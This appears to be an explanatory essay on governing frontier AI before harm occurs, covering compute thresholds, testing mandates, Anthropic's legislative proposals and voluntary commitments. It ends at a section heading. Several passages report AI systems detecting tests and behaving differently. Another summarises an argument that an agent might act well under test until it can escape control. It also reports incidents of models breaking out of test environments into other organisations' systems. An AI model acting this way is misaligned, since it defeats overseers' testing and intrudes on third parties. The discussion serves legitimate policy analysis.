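# Overseeing advanced AI before harm occurs: government capacity and voluntary industry commitments

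## What oversight in advance means and why its timing is hard

Oversight in advance means checking or limiting an AI system before it causes harm, rather than imposing penalties such as fines and lawsuits afterwards. Governments began to pursue the idea seriously in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI policy experts have disagreed about it since. Some want binding tests that a developer must pass before releasing a powerful model. Others would rely on companies' own public promises, or would delay rules until the evidence of harm is firmer. Still others would first build up the government's expertise and license private auditors to do much of the evaluation.

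### Frontier models

The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer, whereas older systems did one specialised job. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numerical values that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train frontier models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for a group of more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

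It is hard to define which models oversight should cover. In July 2023 seven companies made safety promises to the White House that covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a phrase highlighted in Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. That definition keeps up with the technology, but applying it requires comparing every new model with all the others. Legislators have preferred compute thresholds, which apply a rule to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, is the fullest comparison of these rules up to June 2026. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law, is aimed at models above 10²⁶ operations whose developers have annual revenue of at least $500 million.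 The EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to models above 10²⁵ operations and lets the European AI Office add smaller models individually. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models were above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more were between the two thresholds.

Training compute is only a rough measure of danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and stricter California bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024 partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Bengio and colleagues also found that improvements increasingly come from refinements after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and a measure of initial training compute includes neither.

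As AI models become more capable, the question of early checks arises because the same skill can be used for good or harm. A model that writes working code can also help write malware. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out through their own tests that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human direction.

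Penalties after the fact work best when the harm is limited, investigators can trace it, and somebody can pay for it. The American state laws on frontier models address larger harms, with definitions of catastrophe that start at around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Some releases are also irreversible, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer publishes them. These are reasons for oversight before harm occurs, but they do not settle how strict it should be or who should carry it out.

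### The ladder of duties

Most proposals draw on six duties for developers, listed here from least to most strict: publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents, giving outsiders access for tests, undergoing an independent audit, obtaining approval before release, and accepting limits on development itself. Each can be a legal obligation or a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law requires and no regulator can enforce as such.

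A safety framework is a developer's published document saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Leading AI companies promised to write and publish such frameworks in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. In September 2025, California's S.B. 53 made publication a legal duty for the largest developers. A company's framework could be identical before and after the law, but ignoring S.B. 53 would break state law, while a company that abandoned its Seoul promise would face criticism. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry was already doing, which explains the overlap.

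Incident reporting requires more of developers, since they must disclose events they might prefer to keep quiet. The rules differ mainly in how quickly developers must report. California, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill allow 15 days, cut to 24 hours when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allows 72 hours, with the same 24-hour exception. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show how they will meet the AI Act's broadly worded duties, allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for lesser harms. A Michigan bill would let developers decide whether and how to report.

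Testing access lets outsiders examine the model themselves. The tester may be a private evaluator or a government body, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had voluntarily agreed to let CAISI examine models before release. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to evaluate the most powerful models, though they may do so internally. Developers that sign the Code of Practice must use outside evaluators, unless the model closely resembles one already known to be safe or they cannot find qualified experts.

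An audit covers the company as well as the model, checking whether the developer follows its own procedures and whether those procedures are adequate. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired both the *International AI Safety Report* and the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, has argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". Drafts of both RAISE and S.B. 53 required developers to use outside assessors, but the final texts dropped the requirement, so a California developer need only disclose whether it used one. Illinois kept the requirement in its S.B. 315.

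Under pre-release approval, or licensing, a developer cannot release a model until a public authority allows it. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". But the order that the White House issued in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. A developer can still promise to hold a model back until outside testers are satisfied with it.

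Limits on development apply before there is anything to release. They might cap the size of a training run, halt one in progress, or require a developer to be able to shut a model down. Many safety frameworks contain a voluntary version called an if-then commitment, in which the company commits to a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. The measure can include stopping work. S.B. 1047 would have legally required developers to be able to shut their models down, which was among the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement.

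How strict a requirement is and whether it is legally binding are separate questions. A promise to stop training a dangerous model demands far more of a company than a law requiring it to publish a document, but the company can break the promise far more easily.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the classic problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, he argued, people must know that it has or will have them and still be able to change it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify restricting it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a sentence quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

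Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been simple, but no one could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but other technologies had developed around the car, and changing it meant changing them too.

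Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that are "corrigible", meaning that mistakes in them come to light quickly, do little damage and are inexpensive to correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve the timing problem. He also advised keeping several technical options open so that society does not come to depend on one. Frontier developers face a similar choice at every release. A company that offers a model through its own online service, or to a few users first, keeps ways of responding to misuse that it would lose by publishing the weights.

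Croy found a problem with the advice to keep technology corrigible. Corrigibility takes money and time, and deciding how much to invest in it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had said was impossible to forecast. Croy answered that prediction is a matter of degree. Nobody in 1990 could foresee everything that electric cars would bring, but people could foresee far more about them than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car.

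With frontier models, much of the dispute is about that degree. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models have also become more likely to detect that they are being tested and to behave differently when they do. Yet the developers who added biological safeguards in 2025 did so without being able to show that their models were dangerous. They could not rule out the danger, and that was enough to justify a measure they could later relax.

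The same authors call the AI version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. In 1980, Collingridge worried that late control would be expensive. With frontier models, people also worry that harm may occur before controls are in place.

### The pacing problem

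Even a government that knew what to do might act too late. Marchant (2011) argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technologies develop at an accelerating pace while the law is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures deadlock, regulators' procedures become more rigid, and courts take years. This mismatch, known as the pacing problem, leaves some technologies under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

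Andrew Askland's introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) summarises one of Marchant's examples, from American air pollution law. Congress tied a schedule of requirements to the existing ozone limit and made no allowance for a change in that limit, although the same statute directed the Environmental Protection Agency to revise it periodically. When the limit changed, the requirements stopped making sense.

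New York's legislators came close to a similar mistake with RAISE. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025, a draft of the bill singled out models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. If developers had found another way to make small, powerful models, the clause would not have covered them. Legislators removed it from the final text. Most of the frameworks CSIS compared also provide for updating their compute thresholds.

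Marchant's remedies include faster rule-making, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, compulsory periodic reviews, rules that state principles instead of technical detail, and self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own rules. Speed is a reasonable argument for voluntary commitments, since a company can rewrite its safety framework in weeks. Askland warns against letting the law lag behind because technologies become "locked in" as other systems come to depend on them. The law may then be unable to impose a better design, even when everyone can see what it would be.

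The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma need different solutions. Passing laws faster would not tell legislators which models are dangerous. Better tests could help with that, but they would not speed up legislation. The lower rungs of the ladder help reduce the lack of knowledge, because published frameworks, incident reports and outside tests all produce information. Approval and limits on development require information, because an authority needs to know enough to make a good yes-or-no decision.

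### Government capacity

Whether any authority could know enough is a question of government capacity, which has five parts: staff, money, access, authority and independence.

Oversight needs staff who can design, run and interpret tests. Only a handful of firms have the expertise to build frontier models, so a government has to recruit from much the same small pool of people. It also needs money for salaries and for the computing power that serious testing uses. Finally, it needs access to the model, its documentation and the people who made it, early enough to be useful. Bengio and colleagues warn that "red teams", the testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, often miss flaws when they have limited access or resources. If poorly equipped testers find no flaws, that is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.

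Authority is the legal power to demand information, compel a test or stop a release. It is separate from access. CAISI, for example, can examine a model under its agreements because the developer lets it. Independence is the freedom to reach and publish a finding that the company or the current government does not want. Without independence, a regulator may come to serve the industry it regulates, or one firm in it, instead of the public. This is called regulatory capture. CSIS observed that mostly the same few companies had given their views on every framework it studied, which is natural in such a concentrated industry but could also be how capture begins.

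Strength in one part of government capacity does not make up for weakness in another. An agency needs expert staff to judge whether a model should be approved or blocked, for example, but it also needs the authority to stop a dangerous release. Rapid progress in AI makes this capacity harder to build, so the pacing problem affects agencies as well as statutes.

### Chronology

- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments. Eight more follow in September, when the White House calls the promises a "bridge to government action".
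- October 2023: President Biden signs an order on safe AI development, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).
- January 2025: President Trump revokes that order on the first day of the new administration, as Mondaq notes.
- April 2026: Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview a restricted release.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release.
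- 29 September 2026: Companies and Trump sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.
- November 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation for frontier developers in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

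## The case for binding tests before release

Supporters of binding tests want developers to show that a frontier model is acceptably safe before releasing it, and they want an outside body to have the power to stop the release. They argue that this outside check is needed because some of the possible harms are severe and hard to reverse, dangerous capabilities can appear before anyone has measured them, and competition puts slower companies at a disadvantage. Researchers set out this argument in 2023 and 2024, and in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted most of it and called for a law.

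### The argument step by step

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) gave the argument its standard form. Academics and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among its authors. The paper describes three problems that set frontier models apart from most products and make mistakes harder to fix after release. Dangerous capabilities can emerge without warning. Once a model is in use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Capabilities also spread, because others can steal a model, copy it or rebuild it more cheaply.

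The argument relies most on forecasts when it addresses how severe the harm could be. Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 22 colleagues warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024) that AI could enable large-scale crime and automated warfare, and that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems. Amodei had more concrete evidence in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He cited the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI models had become tools of "national strategic consequence", and expected biological risks to follow.

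That is evidence of capability, but no catastrophe has yet confirmed it. In the summer of 2026, several leading developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into or probed websites. None of these incidents appeared to have caused mass deaths or more than $1 billion in losses, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic推AI安全法案* (凤凰网, 2026). Supporters of early tests can reasonably argue that waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of testing, but the size of the risk remains a matter of judgement.

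The claim about unmeasured capabilities has firmer support. Developers train a model on broad tasks rather than programming each ability, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that people often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release. Users then extend the model by connecting it to other software or training it further. This is a reason to test before release, but it also limits what the tests can achieve, since testers mainly find the abilities they think to look for. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to keep monitoring a model after release and to respond to what they learned.

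Supporters of binding tests cite competition as the reason not to leave release decisions to developers. A company that holds a model back for three months loses customers, while the added safety benefits everyone, including its rivals. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause in development only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. A law can impose the same delay on every company it covers, so none of them loses customers to another by being careful.

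Amodei also describes a force in the other direction, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to exert this influence, and that this encourages others to race as well. A race to the top also depends on recruits, customers or journalists noticing a practice, and they are unlikely to notice a dangerous capability that a company did not test for.

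Authors who accept these premises differ on how much power the outside body should have. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, with licensing as one option. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted to put the burden of proof on developers. Each developer would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, as nuclear regulators require. For exceptionally capable systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development and to halt it. They also proposed requirements that would take effect automatically when models reached set capabilities and relax if progress slowed, so that legislators would not have to predict how fast AI would advance.

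Belfield outlines a more gradual route. Developers would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as companies already do for rocket launches and researchers for some high-risk biological experiments. At release there would be another check, and a regulator that was not satisfied could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training of the model instead of refusing release.

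The last step of the argument is the easiest to challenge. The premises show that a developer should not be the only judge of its own model, but not that an outsider would judge better or must be able to block a release. In OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, the outside evaluator could not block deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The case for a veto is that, without one, an evaluator that finds a problem depends on the company to act on it, and the company is still under pressure from its competitors.

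### Agents that testing cannot clear

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), also published in *Science*, argues that a test before release may be the wrong tool for long-term planning agents. These agents choose between plans according to how well each would serve a goal over a long period. Developers can build them through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results.

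Suppose an agent plans how to maximise its reward over many years, and people can withhold that reward. Preventing people from interfering might then serve the agent's goal better than doing what they ask. A sufficiently capable agent could work this out, recognise when it is being tested, and behave well until it had a real opportunity to escape control. Testers would learn little from its good behaviour if they confined it so tightly that it could do no harm, but giving it a real opportunity to escape may itself cause a disaster.

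The paper concluded that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should closely control the resources needed to build them. This limit on development is the strictest duty on the ladder, and a test at release cannot replace it.

The argument has two weak points. There is no agreed measure of "sufficiently capable", so a regulator would struggle to say where the ban begins. The argument also assumes an idealised agent, and models trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning may not pursue reward as single-mindedly. The argument's assumption about testing is less speculative, since newer models already detect some tests and behave differently in them.

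### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

In his June essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic had not asked for binding tests earlier. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is too established to control easily, and writes that laws drafted then were likely to create pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including S.B. 53, RAISE and Illinois's S.B. 315, which would produce evidence for better-aimed rules later. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough. He compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft.

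Anthropic (2026) supplied the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would address four risks:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could accelerate or amplify the other three

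Covered developers would test their models for all four and publish a summary of the results. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, certify each year that they had complied with their own safety frameworks, and report critical incidents within 15 days.

Each developer would have to start working with at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's main claims. Anthropic foresees that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

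Anthropic then offers legislators several ways to give a government agency power over unsafe models. In the main version, the agency could act if the developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could limit these powers by making the agency go to court for each remedy, or by barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

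This is a weaker check than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA certifies the design. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model without an evaluator's prior approval, unless the agency had found a violation. If legislators also barred the agency from relying on its own assessment, it could not block a model that its experts thought dangerous if the developer and the evaluator had both judged it safe. That would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would also mean relying mostly on independent evaluators to detect danger, and Anthropic acknowledges that their field is not yet mature.

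Even so, the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Axios also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

The wording of a blocking power matters as much as its existence. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. Under the draft, according to 凤凰网, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The June framework had required a "significant" risk. An "imminent" risk is much harder to show in a test before release, because testers can establish that a model would help someone make a pathogen but not that anyone is about to ask for that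 help.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argued that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. An Anthropic spokesperson had defended the draft as an expression of the June framework, but after the criticism the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

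### Compute thresholds

Anthropic's framework, like S.B. 53 and the EU's AI Act, uses training compute to help decide which models need scrutiny. A common objection is that compute thresholds miss dangerous models. Governor Newsom raised it when he vetoed S.B. 1047, and *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) develops it, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of compute, so the models just below a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

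Supporters concede that compute is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Belfield agrees that tying the rules to the capabilities themselves would be more direct, but a regulator cannot measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Regulators would use the threshold only to choose which models to examine more closely, and then use the tests to determine which of those are dangerous. Very few companies can afford the largest training runs, so Belfield thinks oversight could concentrate on five to ten companies and leave the rest of the industry alone.

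A dangerous model below the threshold is a harder problem, but testing the largest models can help. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that greater efficiency helps small developers catch up with what large ones could already do, but also helps the large ones go further. The companies with the most compute are therefore likely to discover a dangerous capability first. Tests of their models warn governments of what smaller models will be able to do later and give them time to prepare defences, although they do not stop anyone from releasing the smaller models.

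The other part of the answer is to revise the threshold, but supporters disagree on whether to raise or lower it. Belfield, writing in 2024, described thresholds that would rise over time to keep covering only a few systems. By his figures, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and another increase of that size was possible by 2030. Anthropic notes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Its proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations is half of what GPT-4 used and a tenth of California's threshold. Anthropic would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and that agency would have to choose between keeping the number of regulated models small and keeping up with the spread of dangerous capabilities.

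The financial test in Anthropic's framework creates a separate gap, because it would exempt a developer with little revenue and a research budget under $1 billion even if that developer trained a model using far more than 10²⁵ operations and published the weights. Such a developer could exist, since a leading system can cost less than $1 billion to develop. Belfield expected costs to rise until only the largest companies could compete, but he warned that major improvements in algorithms, or in training a model across many sites, would weaken the case for regulating through compute.

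### From release to development

A check at release does not cover how a company uses a model internally beforehand. This became more concerning in 2026, as AI took over more of the work of developing AI. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

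Pacing differs from pausing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to braking and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. The letter shows that people inside the industry with direct knowledge of the work were also concerned about speed. But it called for the means of slowing down without specifying how fast is too fast. Another commentator in the same collection sympathised with the aim but had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit.

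Amodei's November essay proposed legislation built on five principles:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access inside each company as an employee.
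- A "speed limit" would restrict the use of new models to build their successors.
- Developers could not train or deploy models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

The largest change from June is that the government could block training and internal use as well as release, because keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risks of malfunction and theft. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, describes the result as close to a licence to train. Amodei wanted a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power to block but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

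The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei describes this as a spectrum. AI companies have for years used models for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

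A waiting period requires less of a regulator than a safety test does. The agency must know when a model was ready and what the company has used it for, and must decide whether the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but it does not have to decide whether the model is dangerous. The drawback is that safe models must wait as long as dangerous ones.

Lifland's group estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures come from the group's own model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. He considers the delay helpful but much too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the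 US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

On 30 November, Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of 14 days, shorter than the one it recommends for all companies. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the difference to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demand for new models. Amodei said the period might get longer. The difference is consistent with the claim that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, and is some evidence for a common rule.

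Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to pace development. In September Amodei suggested either limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that reach capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He now prefers thresholds because, as Parekh summarises, they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers compute caps. An agency can enforce a cap by measuring a company's compute use, but to enforce a threshold it must judge both what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough.

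### Where competence enters

Whether a gate does more good than harm depends heavily on the people who operate it, as a simple calculation shows. The net benefit of testing one model is

p·s·L − [(1−p)·f + p·s]·D − c

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models that testers catch, and f is the share of safe models that they wrongly block. L is the loss averted by stopping a dangerous model, D is the cost of delaying any model, and c is the cost of the test. The first term is the expected harm averted. The second is the expected cost of delay, which applies to every blocked model, whether safe or dangerous.

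Suppose that one model in a hundred is dangerous (p = 0.01), and that L = 1000, D = 20 and c = 1 in some common unit. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. The table gives the result for four testers.

| Tester | Dangerous models caught (s) | Safe models wrongly blocked (f) | Net benefit per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both tasks | 0.7 | 0.1 | +3.88 |
| Catches danger but blocks too much | 0.7 | 0.4 | −2.06 |
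| Seldom blocks safe models but misses danger | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.02 |
| Poor at both tasks | 0.2 | 0.4 | −6.96 |

In this example, 10 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. The good tester stops 7 of them and wrongly blocks 99 safe models, while the poor tester stops 2 and wrongly blocks 396. Because dangerous models are rare, even the good tester blocks about 14 safe models for every dangerous one it stops, and the gate is worthwhile only because the averted loss is so large. Improving only the poor tester's ability to catch dangerous models, or only its ability to clear safe ones, is not enough to make the gate worthwhile.

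Supporters can reply that L might be far higher than 1,000, since they are worried about catastrophes. With the other numbers unchanged, the good tester's gate breaks even when L is about 446, and the poor tester's when L is 4,480. A large enough catastrophe therefore justifies even a bad gate, as long as it catches some dangerous models. But if dangerous models can recognise and pass every test, as Cohen and colleagues feared, s falls to zero and the gate is a net loss however large L is.

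A compute threshold helps by raising p, the share of examined models that are dangerous. The gate breaks even when p is about 0.44% for the good tester and about 4.4% for the poor one. Testing every small model would push p below both figures. A threshold limits testing to the models most likely to be dangerous, though it misses some dangerous ones. Belfield's intermediate remedies lower D instead. If a regulator can ask for one more safeguard and let the release go ahead a week later, a mistaken objection does much less harm than a long ban would.

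The calculation omits some effects. Developers who expect a serious test may add safeguards beforehand, in which case the test prevents harm without blocking a release. But a pass from a poor tester may make users less careful. The value of L also depends on other developers, because stopping one company's model averts little harm if a rival outside the rules releases an equally dangerous one a few months later.

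## The case for voluntary commitments

A power to block model releases does more harm than good if the people who use it judge badly, and it achieves little if a rival beyond the law's reach can release an equally dangerous model. Supporters of voluntary commitments base their case on these two weaknesses. They want developers to promise publicly to test and control their models and to let outsiders check the work. Legislation would come later, if at all. President Trump's administration has favoured this approach. In 2026 it set up a voluntary scheme for government testers to see models early, and it backed an accord on how companies should control their own models.

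### What a promise can do that a law cannot

A developer watches its model from the start of training, keeps the records and can change the model at any time. A government tester usually gets access late, and only as much as the developer allows. The incidents of summer 2026 show why early access matters. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. These incidents happened during the companies' own testing, which a government check at the point of release would not have covered.

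The company that knows the most about a model may still be unwilling to share what it knows, and Bengio's objection to companies assessing themselves still applies. The more serious voluntary schemes try to address this objection by adding outside auditors.

Companies can also make voluntary commitments quickly. California took a year to get from the veto of S.B. 1047 to a weaker replacement, whereas the White House accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week. Anthropic's fourth incident became public around 10 September 2026. Less than three weeks later, six companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. However, a company can weaken a promise just as quickly, without anyone's vote.

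Finally, companies can try out a practice before legislators make it compulsory. Several companies had already written safety frameworks by the time California required them, 16 months after the Seoul promises. A voluntary practice that fails is easy to abandon, which is what Collingridge meant by keeping a decision corrigible. But legislators can learn from a trial only if they can see its results.

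Developers can also work out common practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of frontier models, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in July 2023. Such a body can help rivals agree on what counts as a proper test and share what they learn from accidents. However, it has no legal power over its members, and a lenient standard would be cheaper for all of them to meet.

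### The race to the top

These advantages matter little if competition pushes companies to break their promises. Amodei's "race to the top" is the main argument that competition can also reward care. He describes several ways in which one careful company can change the others. Recruits tell rivals why they chose Anthropic, and he thinks customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques the careful company publishes, and its detailed accounts of risk help the public judge the whole industry. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it.

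Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence over the others and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field, but he does not mean that careful companies should hurry to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead several times to act on its principles.

Most of the evidence for this theory is the recollection of a chief executive whose company's strategy depends on it. Others can examine the case of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals, and he notes that the White House accord, signed the same month, recommended similar steps for everyone. The timing fits his account but does not show that Anthropic's example led to the recommendation. Another company's chief executive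 drafted the accord, and the summer's incidents had given all the signatories a reason to act.

Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, much shorter than the one it recommends for everyone, which shows the limits of leading by example. Amodei says the race to the top helps counter a race to the bottom that he considers "very real", and he now wants legislation as well. In his version, some companies act voluntarily first, and the law then requires the same of companies that would not have volunteered.

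### The administration's reasons

The Trump administration is more doubtful about legislation. The opening section of the White House order of 2 June attributes America's lead in AI to the talent of its industry and to the government's refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". China is the main reason for urgency. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) recounts that the White House withdrew an earlier draft on 21 May. Trump had reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competing with Chinese models.

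The government also wants the companies' help. Models that can find software vulnerabilities are useful to defenders, and in the order the government promises to work with the private sector to secure public and private systems. A developer that does not fear punishment may show the government a model earlier and more openly.

When six companies signed the accord in September, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for major developers. But according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

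The argument about competition with China is strongest against rules that cause long delays, since foreign competitors can catch up while a model waits for approval. It is much weaker against a legal duty to report incidents or hire an auditor, which a company can fulfil while it continues to release models.

### Early access under the June order

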